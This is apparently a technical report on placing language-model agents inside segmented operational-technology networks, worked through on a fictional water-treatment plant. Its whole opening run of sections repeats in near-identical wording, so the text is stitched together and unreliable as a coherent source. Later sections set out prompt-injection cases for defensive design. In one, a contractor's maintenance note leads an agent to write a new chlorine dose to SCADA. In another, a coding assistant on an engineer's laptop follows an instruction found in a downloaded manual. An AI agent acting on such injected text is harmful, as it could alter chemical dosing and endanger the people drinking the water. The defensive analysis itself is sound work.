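# Placing language-model agents inside segmented operational technology networks

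## How plant networks are divided, and what a language-model agent is

Operational technology (OT) means the computers and networks that monitor or control physical equipment, such as the systems that open valves in a refinery, control train signals or dose chemicals into drinking water. Information technology (IT) covers office systems such as email, billing and file servers. Industrial sites usually keep the two on separate networks and divide the plant network further into levels and zones, with controlled connections between them, to keep malware on the office network from reaching plant equipment.

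A language-model agent is software that connects a large language model, a program that produces text in response to text, to tools such as a database query, a file search or a command to another system. An agent could be useful in a plant, where operators spend much of a shift reading alarms, trends and logs. But it is useful because it can read widely and act on what it reads, and the network is divided to stop any one program from doing that. Whoever installs an agent has to decide where it runs, what it may read, where its requests go and what it may change.

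### A fictional water works

The running example is a fictional drinking-water treatment plant. It draws water from a river, filters it, adds chlorine to kill germs, holds it in a contact tank for about half an hour while the chlorine acts, and pumps it to a town. Too little chlorine leaves germs alive, and too much makes the water unpleasant and, at higher doses, unsafe.

The works runs on control loops. The 2023 *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes a control loop as having a sensor that measures a physical property, a controller that works out a response from the measurement and a target value (the setpoint), and an actuator, such as a valve or motor, that carries out the response. The controllers at the works are programmable logic controllers (PLCs), industrial computers that read sensors and drive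 valves, pumps and motors. The chlorine PLC multiplies the dose setpoint by the flow of water and runs the dosing pump at the result, so a dose of 1.5 milligrams per litre at 400 cubic metres an hour comes to 600 grams of chlorine an hour. It does the same calculation when the setpoint is far too high, so if somebody enters 15 milligrams per litre, the pump feeds 6 kilograms an hour unless an engineer has programmed a limit.

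Operators supervise the PLCs through supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) software. It polls the PLCs at fixed intervals (5 or 60 seconds in NIST's examples), shows the readings on screens called the human-machine interface (HMI), raises alarms and sends new setpoints to the PLCs. Each named data point, such as a pump's run state or a tank level, is a tag. The works has 4,000 tags. A database called the historian records tag values over time. A copy of it sits in a buffer network between plant and office, so that office staff can write reports without accessing the original.

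The staff want an agent for two jobs. The first is to explain alarms. If an alarm reports low chlorine at the tank outlet, for example, the dosing pump may have slowed, the flow may have jumped, the sensor may be dirty, or a technician may have taken the analyser out for calibration that morning without noting it on the board. The second is to propose changes to the chlorine dose, which an experienced operator now works out from the trends and partly from habit.

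### Why safety and uptime come first

In an office system, the main security concern is who can see the data and whether anyone has altered it. For OT, NIST puts human safety first, followed by protection of the process. NIST writes in its guide that "Any security measure that impairs safety is unacceptable." By this rule, a firewall that delays an emergency stop is unacceptable, however many attacks it blocks.

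Availability comes next because the physical process continues even when the computers stop. A town still needs water while a server restarts, for example. NIST notes that even momentary downtime may be unacceptable in OT and that owners often have to schedule outages days or weeks ahead. Patches have to wait for those outages and for testing by both the vendor and the plant. Equipment also stays in service for 10 to 15 years, compared with three to five for office hardware. Plants therefore contain a lot of old equipment, much of which lacks encryption, password protection or error logging and may not have enough spare memory to add them. Many sensors and actuators cannot authenticate themselves, so someone with access to the right wire can replay or forge a reading.

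Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC, 2026) says OT has long centred on safety, uptime and continuity of operation, and is now more connected than it was. The six principles for OT from ASD's ACSC, the Australian cyber security centre, and its partner agencies begin with "Safety is paramount" and include separating OT from all other networks. If a twelve-year-old PLC cannot check who is sending it commands, the network around it has to control who can reach it.

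*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight other American and foreign agencies, uses "safety" only to mean protection from physical harm to people or property. AI developers use the word much more loosely. They may call a model "safe" because it refuses rude requests, but that has no bearing on whether a plant's water is safe to drink.

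### The Purdue levels

The most common way to divide a plant network is the Purdue model, which originated at Purdue University in the early 1990s. It sorts systems by what they do, from the machinery at level 0 to the company's head office at level 5.

| Level | Function | A device at the example works |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Enterprise network: services for the whole company | The water company's email server |
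| 4 | Business network of one site | The works manager's office PC |
| 3.5 | DMZ: buffer between plant and office | The copy of the historian |
| 3 | Supervision and support for the whole site | The historian |
| 2 | Supervision of one process | The SCADA server for treatment |
| 1 | Local controllers | The chlorine PLC |
| 0 | Field devices | The chlorine dosing pump |

The levels also run at different speeds. ISAGCA's *OT Security Dozen Part 3*, a guest post on an automation-industry security alliance's blog, gives level 4 a timescale of months down to shifts, and level 3 one of shifts down to seconds. Control loops further down can cycle in milliseconds. Chlorine dosing is slower because the water takes half an hour to cross the tank. An agent that needs several seconds or even a minute to answer is therefore fast enough for the job the staff have in mind, but much too slow to hold a pump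 at a steady speed.

Mathezer's *The Purdue Model*, an introduction for the training organisation SANS, explains that the order matters for security because devices further down have more access to the critical process and fewer defences of their own. They rely on the levels above and on the network for protection. Two restrictions follow. NIST recommends firewall rules that permit connections only between adjacent levels, so a level 4 computer cannot connect directly to anything at levels 2, 1 or 0. Mathezer advises against letting anything below level 4 reach the internet. An agent at level 3 that calls a model on the public internet breaks the second restriction unless something in between relays the call.

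The model was meant to describe how industrial and business systems relate to one another and, as Mathezer points out, was not designed for security. Versions of it also differ. Mathezer lists HMIs and historians at both level 2 and level 3, depending on how much of the site they cover. According to *Revisiting the Relevance of the Industrial DMZ (iDMZ)*, a post from the security vendor Tripwire, the original 1990 publication put the operator's console at level 1, and some current diagrams put it at level 3. CISA takes its version from Santander Pelaez (2023), in *Controlling network access to ICS systems*, who took his from a SANS course. A reviewer therefore learns little from the statement that "the agent will sit at level 3". A useful design names the network segment and the machines that share it with the agent.

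Some practitioners think the model is obsolete. Mathezer recounts a 2019 conference debate in which Brad Hegrat argued that the merging of IT and OT had made it so. Joel Langill conceded that the model was probably dead as a network architecture but defended it as a record of why engineers built a hierarchy. Mathezer favours keeping it as a way of thinking about where defences go. That seems right for this report, since cloud services and remote access have blurred the boundaries without changing what a PLC does.

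Real networks can also be much less divided than their diagrams show. In July 2023, Santander Pelaez searched Shodan, an index of devices reachable from the public internet, and found 499 HMIs that anyone could open and 25,234 devices using Modbus, a common industrial protocol. Almost half of those HMIs used a remote-desktop program without authentication. The counts are rough because some entries may be decoys set up by researchers. Still, anyone planning an agent should check which divisions exist in the cabinets and firewalls before relying on the diagram.

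### The DMZ

Security engineers later added the buffer at level 3.5 to the original Purdue model, borrowing the military term "demilitarised zone", or DMZ, for it. All traffic between office and plant must stop there, so nothing passes straight through in either direction.

SANS describes the DMZ as a staging and inspection area over which neither side has full control. In the preferred pattern, one side pushes data in and the other pulls it out when needed. At the works, the historian at level 3 pushes new readings to its copy in the DMZ, and an office PC at level 4 fetches them from the copy. The office PC never opens a connection to the historian. If a criminal takes over that PC, the next thing they can reach is a copy of some old readings, so the water supply is not yet in danger.

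A brokered connection ends at an intermediary that relays only permitted traffic. ISAGCA warns against using a simple proxy that forwards whatever arrives, because it can pass an attack along with the legitimate traffic. A stricter alternative is a one-way transfer, in which hardware (a data diode or unidirectional gateway) lets data move in only one direction. This works well for copying historian data, but not for anything that has to send a question to a model on the other side and receive an answer.

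NIST observes that plants vary considerably in how they control connections leaving the control network, and recommends outbound rules as strict as the inbound ones. Plants that have worried for years about inbound threats may still have fairly loose outbound rules. Those rules govern the connection an agent uses when it sends plant data to a model for comment.

### Zones, conduits and security levels

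The other scheme comes from IEC 62443, a series of standards for industrial control system security that the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) develops with a committee of the International Society of Automation. The plant owner assesses risk and uses the result to group equipment into zones, each containing assets with the same security requirements. A conduit is a defined and controlled communication path between zones. The owner then sets a target security level for each zone and conduit.

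Each of the four security levels calls for countermeasures against a stronger adversary than the one before. ISAGCA's shorthand puts attackers with no particular target at level 1, hobbyists and hacktivists at level 2, professional hackers at level 3 and nation states at level 4. Security levels are unrelated to Purdue levels, though people confuse the two. A PLC at Purdue level 1 may well belong in a zone with security level 3.

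A zone's security level is strictly a list of seven numbers, one for each of the standard's basic requirements:

1. identification and authentication
2. control over what each user may do
3. system integrity
4. data confidentiality
5. restricted data flow
6. timely response to events
7. availability of resources

The IEC gives (3, 3, 3, 1, 2, 1, 3) as an example. The fourth number is low because that zone does not aim for secrecy, though forged commands and outages there would be serious. The chlorine zone at the works might get a similar list, since chlorine readings need little secrecy and a forged setpoint could make people ill. If an old PLC cannot meet a requirement, the standard accepts a compensating countermeasure, such as a protective device in front of it.

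I would not leave that low fourth number alone once an agent arrives.

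## How plant networks are divided, and what a language-model agent is

Operational technology (OT) is the computers and networks that monitor or control physical equipment, such as the systems that open valves in a refinery, signal trains or dose chemicals into drinking water. Information technology (IT) covers office systems such as email, billing and file servers. Industrial sites usually keep the two on separate networks and divide the plant side further into levels and zones, with controlled connections between them, to prevent malware in the accounts department from reaching the controls of a pump.

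A language-model agent is software that connects a large language model, a program that produces text in reply to text, to tools such as a database query, a file search or a command to another system. An agent could be useful in a plant, where operators spend much of a shift reading alarms, trends and logs. But it is useful because it reads widely and acts on what it reads, and the network is divided to stop any one program from doing that. Whoever installs an agent has to decide where it runs, what it may read, where its requests go and what it may change.

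### A fictional water works

The running example is a fictional drinking-water works. It draws water from a river, filters it, adds chlorine to kill pathogens, holds it in a contact tank for about half an hour so the chlorine can act, and pumps it to a town. Too little chlorine leaves pathogens alive, and too much makes the water unpleasant and, at higher doses, unsafe.

The works runs on control loops. The 2023 *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* from NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes a control loop as a sensor that measures a physical property, a controller that works out a response from the measurement and a target value (the setpoint), and an actuator, such as a valve or motor, that carries out the response. The controllers at the works are programmable logic controllers (PLCs), industrial computers that read sensors and drive valves, pumps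 and motors. The chlorine PLC multiplies the dose setpoint by the flow of water and runs the dosing pump at the result, so a dose of 1.5 milligrams per litre at 400 cubic metres an hour comes to 600 grams of chlorine an hour. If somebody enters a setpoint that is far too high, such as 15, the pump feeds 6 kilograms an hour, unless an engineer has programmed a limit.

Operators supervise the PLCs through supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) software. It polls the PLCs at fixed intervals (5 or 60 seconds in NIST's examples), shows the readings on screens called the human-machine interface (HMI), raises alarms and sends new setpoints to the PLCs. A tag is a named data point, such as a pump's run state or a tank level, and the works has 4,000 of them. A database called the historian records tag values over time. A copy of it sits in a buffer network between plant and office, so office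 staff can write reports without accessing the original.

The staff want an agent to explain alarms and propose changes to the chlorine dose, which an experienced operator now works out from trends and habit. A low-chlorine alarm at the tank outlet, for example, might occur because the dosing pump has slowed, the flow has jumped, the sensor is dirty, or a technician took the analyser out for calibration that morning without noting it on the board.

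### Why safety and uptime come first

In an office system, the main security concerns are who can see the data and whether anyone has altered it. For OT, NIST puts human safety first and protection of the process second, and states that "Any security measure that impairs safety is unacceptable." By that rule, a firewall that delays an emergency stop is unacceptable, however many attacks it blocks.

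Availability matters so much because the physical process, such as supplying a town with water, continues even when the computers stop. NIST notes that even momentary downtime may be unacceptable in OT and that owners often have to schedule outages days or weeks ahead. Patches wait for those outages, and for testing by both the vendor and the plant. Equipment also tends to stay in service for 10 to 15 years, compared with three to five for office hardware. A plant can therefore contain a lot of old equipment that lacks encryption, password protection or error logging, and may have no spare memory to add them. Many sensors and actuators cannot authenticate themselves, so someone with access to the right wire can replay or forge a reading.

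These habits are older than many of the connections. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC, 2026) says OT has long centred on safety, uptime and continuity of operation, and has become more connected. The six OT principles from ASD's ACSC, the Australian cyber security centre, and its partner agencies also begin with "Safety is paramount", and include separating OT from all other networks. If a twelve-year-old PLC cannot verify the source of its commands, the network around it has to control what can reach it.

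*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies, uses "safety" only for physical safety, meaning protection from harm to people or property. AI developers use the word much more loosely. They may call a model "safe" because it reliably refuses rude requests, which has no bearing on whether a treatment plant's water is safe.

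### The Purdue levels

The most familiar way to divide a plant network is the Purdue model, which originated at Purdue University in the early 1990s. It sorts systems by what they do, from the machinery at level 0 to the company's head office at level 5.

| Level | Function | A device at the example works |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Enterprise network: services for the whole company | The water company's email server |
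| 4 | Business network of one site | The works manager's office PC |
| 3.5 | DMZ: buffer between plant and office | The copy of the historian |
| 3 | Supervision and support for the whole site | The historian |
| 2 | Supervision of one process | The SCADA server for treatment |
| 1 | Local controllers | The chlorine PLC |
| 0 | Field devices | The chlorine dosing pump |

The levels also run at different speeds. ISAGCA's *OT Security Dozen Part 3*, a guest post on the blog of an automation-industry security alliance, puts level 4 on a time scale of months down to shifts, and level 3 on one of shifts down to seconds. Control loops further down can cycle in milliseconds. Chlorine dosing is slow by comparison, because the water takes half an hour to cross the tank. An agent that takes several seconds or even a minute to answer is therefore fast enough for the job the staff have in mind, though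 it would be far too slow to hold a pump at a steady speed.

*The Purdue Model*, Mathezer's introduction for the training organisation SANS, explains that the order of the levels matters for security because devices further down have more access to the critical process and fewer defences of their own. They rely on the levels above and on the network for protection. NIST accordingly recommends firewall rules that permit connections only between adjacent levels, so that a level 4 computer cannot connect directly to anything at levels 2, 1 or 0. Mathezer adds that nothing below level 4 should have access to the internet. An agent at level 3 that calls a model on the public internet goes against that advice unless something in between relays the call.

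Mathezer points out that the model was designed to describe how industrial and business systems relate to one another, not for security. Versions of it also differ. Mathezer lists HMIs and historians at both level 2 and level 3, depending on how much of the site they cover. According to *Revisiting the Relevance of the Industrial DMZ (iDMZ)*, a post from the security vendor Tripwire, the original 1990 publication put the operator's console at level 1, and some current diagrams put it at level 3. CISA takes its version from Santander Pelaez (2023), *Controlling network access to ICS systems*, who took his from a SANS course. Because of these differences, a reviewer learns little from the statement "the agent will sit at level 3". A useful design names the network segment and the machines that share it.

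Some practitioners think the model is obsolete. Mathezer describes a 2019 conference debate in which Brad Hegrat argued that the merging of IT and OT had made it so. His opponent, Joel Langill, conceded that the model was probably obsolete as a network architecture but defended it as a record of why engineers built a hierarchy. Mathezer favours keeping it as a way of thinking about where defences go. That seems right here, since cloud services and remote access have blurred the boundaries but haven't changed what a PLC does.

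Real networks can also be much less divided than their diagrams show. In July 2023 Santander Pelaez searched Shodan, an index of devices that answer on the public internet, and found 499 HMIs that anyone could open and 25,234 devices that use Modbus, a common industrial protocol. Almost half of those HMIs ran a remote-desktop program without authentication. The counts are rough because some entries in the index may be decoys set up by researchers. Still, anyone planning an agent should check which divisions exist in the cabinets and firewalls before relying on the diagram.

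### The DMZ

Security engineers later added the buffer at level 3.5 and borrowed the military term "demilitarised zone", or DMZ, for it. Traffic between the office and the plant, in either direction, must stop there and not pass straight through.

SANS describes the DMZ as a staging and inspection area that neither side fully controls. The preferred pattern is for one side to push data in and the other to pull it out when needed. At the works, the historian at level 3 pushes new readings to its copy in the DMZ, and an office PC at level 4 fetches them from there without ever connecting to the historian. If a criminal takes over that PC, they can next reach the copy of old readings, but that access does not yet threaten the water supply.

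A brokered connection ends at an intermediary, which relays only the permitted traffic. ISAGCA warns against using a simple proxy that forwards whatever arrives, because it can pass an attack along with the legitimate traffic. The stricter alternative is a one-way transfer, in which hardware (a data diode or unidirectional gateway) lets data move in only one direction. This suits copying historian data, but not software that must query a model on the other side and receive an answer.

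Outbound traffic probably deserves more attention than it gets. NIST observes that plants vary considerably in how they control connections leaving the control network, and recommends that they consider making outbound rules as strict as inbound ones. A plant that has focused for years on inbound threats may still have fairly loose outbound rules, and an agent that sends plant data to a model for comment uses outbound connections.

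### Zones, conduits and security levels

IEC 62443, a series of standards for the security of industrial control systems, provides another scheme. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) develops the series with a committee of the International Society of Automation. The plant owner first assesses risk, then uses the result to group equipment into zones. The assets in a zone have the same security requirements. A conduit is a defined and controlled communication path between zones. The owner then sets a target security level for each zone and conduit.

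There are four security levels, each calling for countermeasures against a stronger adversary than the last. In ISAGCA's shorthand, level 1 covers attackers with no particular target, level 2 covers hobbyists and hacktivists, level 3 covers professional hackers and level 4 covers nation states. Security levels are unrelated to Purdue levels, so a PLC at Purdue level 1 may well belong in a zone with security level 3.

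A zone's security level is strictly a list of seven numbers, one for each of the standard's basic requirements:

1. identification and authentication
2. control over what each user may do
3. system integrity
4. data confidentiality
5. restricted data flow
6. timely response to events
7. availability of resources

The IEC gives (3, 3, 3, 1, 2, 1, 3) as an example, where the fourth number is low because secrecy is not an aim within that zone. The chlorine zone at the works might get a similar list, since chlorine readings need little secrecy but a forged setpoint could make people ill. If an old PLC cannot meet a requirement, the standard accepts a compensating countermeasure, such as a protective device in front of it.

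An owner who rated confidentiality low while OT data stayed on site may have been right at the time, but has to reassess that rating when an agent starts to read the data in bulk and send it elsewhere. ASD's ACSC and its partners call OT data extremely valuable, and CISA warns that attackers can use centralised operational data to plan a more targeted attack on the process. A single chlorine reading reveals little, but five years of data from 4,000 tags, together with alarm settings and maintenance notes, show how the plant runs and where it is weak.

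Purdue levels and zones divide the same plant differently. The chlorine PLC and the PLC that runs the sludge pumps both sit at Purdue level 1 because they do the same kind of work. But an attack on the chlorine could poison people, while an attack on the sludge pumps would mostly make a mess, so the two PLCs belong in different zones. The chlorine PLC, its sensor, its pump and the small operator panel on the wall next to it span levels 0 to 2 and could form a single zone. The rule about adjacent levels follows from the top-to-bottom order of the Purdue model. Zones have no such order, and a conduit exists only because somebody has listed it and accepted the risk.

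Most plants can use both levels and zones, and ISAGCA suggests starting with the split between levels 3 and 4 and the DMZ before drawing zones further down. An agent is easier to describe in terms of zones because it may not fit in a single level. It may read alarms from level 2 and maintenance notes from level 4, and consult a model in another country. A description based on zones can cover the security requirements of each part of the agent and the conduits those parts need.

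### The agent loop

CISA defines AI agents as software that can process data, make decisions and initiate autonomous actions. A language-model agent does this through a loop between programs that may run on different machines. The agent program sends text to a model, receives the reply and carries out any actions in it. The model runs on a server called the model endpoint, which can be inside the plant or in a provider's data centre. A tool server offers functions such as reading or writing a tag, often over the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools.

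For the low-chlorine alarm at the works, the loop runs as follows.

1. The agent program assembles the context, which is all the text the model will receive: standing instructions from the engineers, the alarm, and a list of the available tools with a description of each.
2. The agent program sends the context to the model endpoint.
3. The endpoint returns a reply that contains a tool call. This is a piece of structured text with the name of a tool and the values to use, here a request for the last six hours of the chlorine tag at the tank outlet.
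4. The agent program passes the call to the tool server, which fetches the readings from the historian copy and returns them.
5. The agent program adds the readings to the context and sends the whole text, now longer, to the endpoint again.

The next reply may contain a tool call for the speed of the dosing pump, and the one after that a call for the morning's maintenance log. The loop ends when a reply contains only an explanation for the operator, or when the agent program reaches a limit on the number of rounds.

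Two features of this loop affect where its parts should go. The model produces only text, so every action happens in the agent program or the tool server, and engineers can put checks there that do not depend on the model behaving correctly. The context also accumulates. Usually, the agent program sends out the chlorine readings from the first round again with every later call, and a misleading line from the maintenance log stays in the context until the task ends.

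Replies to the same input can also vary because, as CISA notes, engineers usually build randomness into language models. This fits poorly with operational technology, where, according to NIST, high availability requires exhaustive testing before deployment. A tester can test a PLC program and expect the same results next month, while a hundred good answers from an agent are evidence, but no guarantee, that the next will be good. Official guidance on this variability is still at an early stage. NIST wrote its guide before agents of this kind were common, and its *Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2026) began a revision that would add or expand guidance on artificial intelligence, among other technologies.

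Prompt injection occurs when an agent reads data containing text that the model treats as an instruction. This is possible because the model receives the engineers' instructions and the plant's data in the same context, with no dependable barrier between them.

CISA lists prompt injection among the risks specific to AI systems. How much damage it can do depends on the agent's write path, meaning every route by which the agent's output can change a tag, a setpoint or a controller program. One such route is a tool that writes the chlorine dose into SCADA. The works could leave that tool out and let the agent only display "raise the dose from 1.5 to 1.7" on a screen, but if an operator then types in 1.7 because the screen suggested it, the agent's output has still changed the setpoint.

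## Drawing the agent and its connections on the zone map

On a network drawing, the agent at the works might appear as a single box labelled "AI server". That box leaves out most of what a reviewer needs, because an agent's parts run in different places and hold different things. IEC 62443-3-2, which covers risk assessment for system design, sets out a procedure that exposes these parts. The owner defines the system, assesses the initial risk, partitions the system into zones and conduits, assesses those in detail, documents the result and approves it. The committee had control equipment in mind, but the procedure also works for an agent if the owner lists its parts honestly at the start.

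### Defining the system

The owner begins by drawing a boundary around the "system under consideration" and marking every point where someone could get in. For the works, the system should include everything used to explain alarms and propose doses. If the engineers draw the boundary around only the server the vendor delivers, they miss the model endpoint in another company's data centre, a file of passwords and a screen in the control room.

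| Part | What it does or holds | What an intruder gains from it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent program | Assembles the context and carries out tool calls | Use of every tool the agent has |
| Model endpoint | Turns the context into a reply | The plant data in each request, and control of the replies |
| Tool servers | Run queries and commands on other systems | Use of those systems without going through the model |
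| Credentials | Passwords, keys and access tokens | The agent's access, from any machine with a network path |
| Stored memory | Notes from past tasks that the agent program adds to later contexts | Influence over tasks that have not started yet |
| Logs | Past contexts, replies and tool calls | A description of the plant, or a chance to erase evidence |
| User's screen | Shows explanations and proposals, and takes approvals | Influence over what the operator believes |

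Engineers tend to leave credentials and memory off drawings because neither is a machine. But a tool server that holds the SCADA password and doesn't check its callers gives SCADA access to anyone who can connect to it. Concern about tool servers led the US National Security Agency (NSA) to publish a sheet on security design for MCP in May 2026.

The map should also show where the agent's logs are stored. CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), written with four other US departments and agencies, recommends pushing the logs of privileged sessions out of the OT network over a path that can't be used to control anything inside it. But an agent's logs contain its contexts, so pushing them out moves a good deal of plant data to a less protected network. The log store therefore needs the same confidentiality rating as the agent.

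### The initial risk assessment

In the initial assessment, the owner estimates the worst outcome assuming that no protective measures work. For an agent that can write the chlorine dose, that outcome would come from a setpoint like the 15 milligrams per litre in the earlier example. The first overdosed water would reach the tank outlet after about half an hour, by which time the pump would have added 3 kilograms of chlorine. The operators would have that half hour to notice the setpoint before they had to rely on the outlet analyser.

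An agent with no write tool can also do serious harm. Suppose the dosing pump slows, the low-chlorine alarm sounds, and the agent wrongly attributes the alarm to a dirty sensor. If the operator sends a technician to clean the sensor, poorly disinfected water goes out to the town in the meantime. Removing the write tool therefore lowers the risk, but the assessment still needs to cover harm from the agent's wrong explanations.

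The owner then compares the worst case with the risk the company has decided it can tolerate. If the worst case is tolerable, the detailed assessment is unnecessary. Both versions of the agent at the works need the assessment because their worst cases are not tolerable.

### Partitioning into zones and conduits

Under the standard, the owner separates business systems from control systems and keeps safety equipment apart from both. Temporarily connected devices, wireless devices and devices that connect through outside networks should also have their own zones.

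Most of the agent's parts are easy to sort this way. The model endpoint is on an outside network, so it gets its own zone, and the water company can impose security requirements on that zone only through a contract. The maintenance system belongs to the business side, and the chlorine PLC stays in its existing zone. The agent program is harder to place because it exchanges text with all three.

For a first draft, the engineers put the agent program on its own server in the DMZ so that they have something to draw. The arguments for and against each level come later. The table has one row for each new connection. HTTPS is the encrypted web protocol, SQL is a database query language, and OPC UA is a common protocol for exchanging plant data.

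| From | To | Protocol | Who opens it | What it carries | What crosses back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm forwarder, level 3 | Agent program, DMZ | HTTPS | Alarm forwarder | Alarm text, tag, time | Receipt |
| Agent program | Historian tool server, DMZ | MCP over HTTPS | Agent program | Tag names, time range | Tool descriptions, readings |
| Historian tool server | Historian copy, DMZ | SQL | Historian tool server | Query | Readings |
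| Agent program | Maintenance tool server, level 4 | MCP over HTTPS | Agent program | Search terms | Tool descriptions, notes by staff and contractors |
| Agent program | Model endpoint, at the provider | HTTPS through a relay | Agent program | The whole context | Reply, with any tool calls |
| Operator's screen, level 3 | Agent program | HTTPS | Operator's browser | Questions, approvals | Explanations, proposed doses |
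| Agent program | Write tool server, level 3 | MCP over HTTPS | Agent program | New dose setpoint | Tool descriptions, result |
| Write tool server | SCADA server, level 2 | OPC UA | Write tool server | Write to the dose tag | Success or error |
| Agent program | Log store, level 4 | Encrypted syslog | Agent program | Contexts, replies, tool calls | Network acknowledgements only |
| Vendor's engineer | Agent server, through a jump host in the DMZ | Remote desktop | Vendor's engineer | Commands, updates | Screen contents, files |

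CISA strongly recommends a jump host, a hardened machine that serves as the only entry point for remote access. Its guide also calls for multifactor authentication and continuous monitoring on that machine.

Network drawings usually lack the last column. A firewall typically checks who opens a connection and then lets the replies through, so a rule that allows the agent program only to open connections to the model endpoint still lets the model's reply in. Tool descriptions also come back over connections the agent program opens, so whoever maintains a tool server can add text to the model's input before any query has run.

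### Why the agent joins the zones it touches

The problem appears when a reviewer follows a piece of text through the table. A reviewer who checked each row separately could approve them all, because the maintenance row only fetches notes and the write row carries a single number from one known server to another.

Suppose a contractor with an ordinary office account closes a job in the maintenance system and adds a note. The next morning a low-chlorine alarm arrives, and the agent program searches the maintenance notes and sends the contractor's note to the model endpoint as part of the context. The reply contains a call to the write tool, so the agent program passes a new dose to the write tool server, which writes it to SCADA, and the chlorine PLC changes the speed of the pump. Text from level 4 has changed the chlorine dose, although the contractor's PC never opened a connection to SCADA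 and the firewalls enforced every rule correctly.

An agent that reads from a low-trust zone and writes to a high-trust one therefore joins the two zones, even if the firewall diagram shows them as separate. Kenneth Biba addressed the general problem in the 1970s with an integrity model in which a program may not read data less trustworthy than itself or write to anything more trustworthy. One variant lets the program read anything but lowers its trust level to that of the least trustworthy data it has read. Under that variant, the agent drops to the trust level of the notes field as soon as the search returns.

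Operators already read email from outside the company and then set the chlorine dose, and nobody redraws the zone map for them. This is a fair objection to redrawing it for an agent, since criminals do trick people with email. But an operator is trained, knows what chlorine does, and would probably call somebody before following a strange instruction in a maintenance note. A company can't rely on a model to do the same every time. The operator is also part of the write path, so requiring the operator's approval does not by itself stop the contractor's text from affecting the pump.

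Ordinary software joins zones too. A script might copy the river level from a public website into SCADA, for example, but it passes only one number, and engineers can decide what happens if that number is wrong. They can limit the agent in the same way. If the write tool server accepts only doses between 1.2 and 1.8 milligrams per litre, even the worst note in the maintenance system can move the pump only between 480 and 720 grams an hour at the usual flow. The agent therefore joins the zones only to the extent of what the write path accepts. The limit has to be in the write tool server or the PLC, not in the model's instructions.

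Rearranging the connections adds only limited protection. The engineers could have the write tool server collect proposed doses from the DMZ, so that no connection opens from the DMZ into level 3. That is better firewall practice, but the same doses would still reach level 3. The engineers could also split the agent in two, with one half reading maintenance notes and the other writing doses. If the first half passes a written summary to the second, the summary may still contain the contractor's words. The split helps if the first half can pass on only an answer from a fixed list, such as whether the analyser is out for calibration.

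Stored memory can carry the problem from one task to another. If the agent program saves a line from the contractor's note on Monday and adds it to the context on Thursday, the agent reads the note in one task and writes in another, so someone who checks only Thursday's connections will find nothing from level 4. Clearing the memory between tasks, or keeping separate memory for tasks that can write, removes that route.

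An agent doesn't connect a low-trust zone to a high-trust one if it reads only from zones at least as trustworthy as the one it writes to. At the works, such an agent would use alarms and chlorine readings but not maintenance notes. It would explain fewer alarms, because a technician's note is sometimes the only evidence that the analyser was out of service.

The reviewer can show the problem by drawing a line on the map directly from the maintenance system to the SCADA server and asking whether anyone would have approved that conduit. If not, the engineers have to remove the notes, remove the write tool, or restrict what can pass from the notes to the tool.

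### Detailed assessment, documentation and approval

In the detailed assessment, the owner lists the threats, weaknesses, consequences and their likelihood for each zone and conduit. The owner then sets the target security level, accounts for the protections already in place and checks whether the remaining risk is tolerable.

The agent's zone should have a different list from the chlorine zone, which was (3, 3, 3, 1, 2, 1, 3) in the earlier example. A sensible list for the agent program might be (3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 2, 1). Confidentiality, the fourth number, rises because the agent collects plant data. Restricted data flow, the fifth, rises because the agent program connects in so many directions. Availability, the last, falls because the works ran without the agent last year and should be able to do so again. CISA advises owners to design each segment to keep running without outside networks,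 and an agent that the operators cannot do without would go against that advice.

The likelihood column is difficult to fill in. An engineer can estimate how often a valve sticks from years of maintenance records, but nobody has comparable records of how often a plant agent acts on a misleading note. The owner can instead borrow from the zero-trust approach, which assumes that an intruder is already inside. That means assuming that someone will mislead the agent and judging the design by what happens next.

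The documentation should include the zone drawing, the connection table and the assumptions behind them. For an agent, it should also list the model's name and version, the standing instructions, the tools and how long the memory lasts, because changes to these can alter the map without any new cable or firewall rule. For example, if an update lets the maintenance tool server open email attachments as well as notes, the agent gains a new low-trust source over a connection the owner has already approved.

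CISA says all changes should go through a formal management-of-change process, with engineering, safety and operational reviews and a full backup before and after. The plant should use the same process for new tools, new standing instructions and new model versions. The provider could also replace the model without any action by plant staff, so the contract should fix the model version or require notice of changes.

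The procedure ends with approval by the managers accountable for the safety and reliability of the process. At the works, that might be the water company's operations director, but not the vendor or the head of the IT project. The director should see the remaining risk in plain terms, such as "a false maintenance note could move the chlorine dose anywhere between 1.2 and 1.8 without a second check". A rating such as "Residual AI risk: medium" is too vague to accept or reject.

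### Agents that nobody placed

An engineer at the works may already be using an agent that nobody proposed and that has no row in the connection table. Suppose she has installed a coding assistant on her laptop to help with PLC programs. The laptop has the PLC programming software, a saved SCADA password and permission to connect to level 2 during maintenance. The assistant can read files and run commands with her account. She also uses the laptop for email and the web, so the assistant can read low-trust text and reach a high-trust zone.

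The assistant will not stand out at the firewall, because its commands come from an authorised machine under an authorised account. *The Cyberattack That Matters Most May Never Steal A File*, an opinion piece in Eurasia Review, makes the same point about intruders. An engineering workstation must sometimes program a controller, so whoever controls the workstation may get a route that the plant built for legitimate maintenance. An assistant that follows a bad instruction in a downloaded manual would use the same route, even though nobody had broken into the workstation.

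Multifactor authentication does not help much here either. The engineer's code proves that she is present when she logs in each morning, but the assistant then works inside the session she opened. It may do so even through a jump host, if it can read her screen and type into the remote window. The same applies to contractors, whose laptops the works doesn't manage. In MeriTalk's *Experts Urge Feds to Adapt Zero Trust to Protect Critical Infrastructure*, Walid Dimachkie of the security vendor Appgate advises agencies to assume that intruders may already control contractors' devices, and to route vendor sessions through an intermediary that staff can watch and cut off. Appgate sells access-control products, but the advice also applies to assistants.

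These agents are harder to find than machines, and organisations struggle to find even their machines. In September 2026, the US Government Accountability Office reported that only seven of 22 civilian agencies had fully met a requirement to list their networked OT and internet-connected devices, two years after the lists were due (Infosecurity Magazine, *OT Coalition Urges CISA to Mandate Federal OT Security*). An agent is a program that may run on a device already on the list, and it can arrive in an update to software that the company approved long ago.

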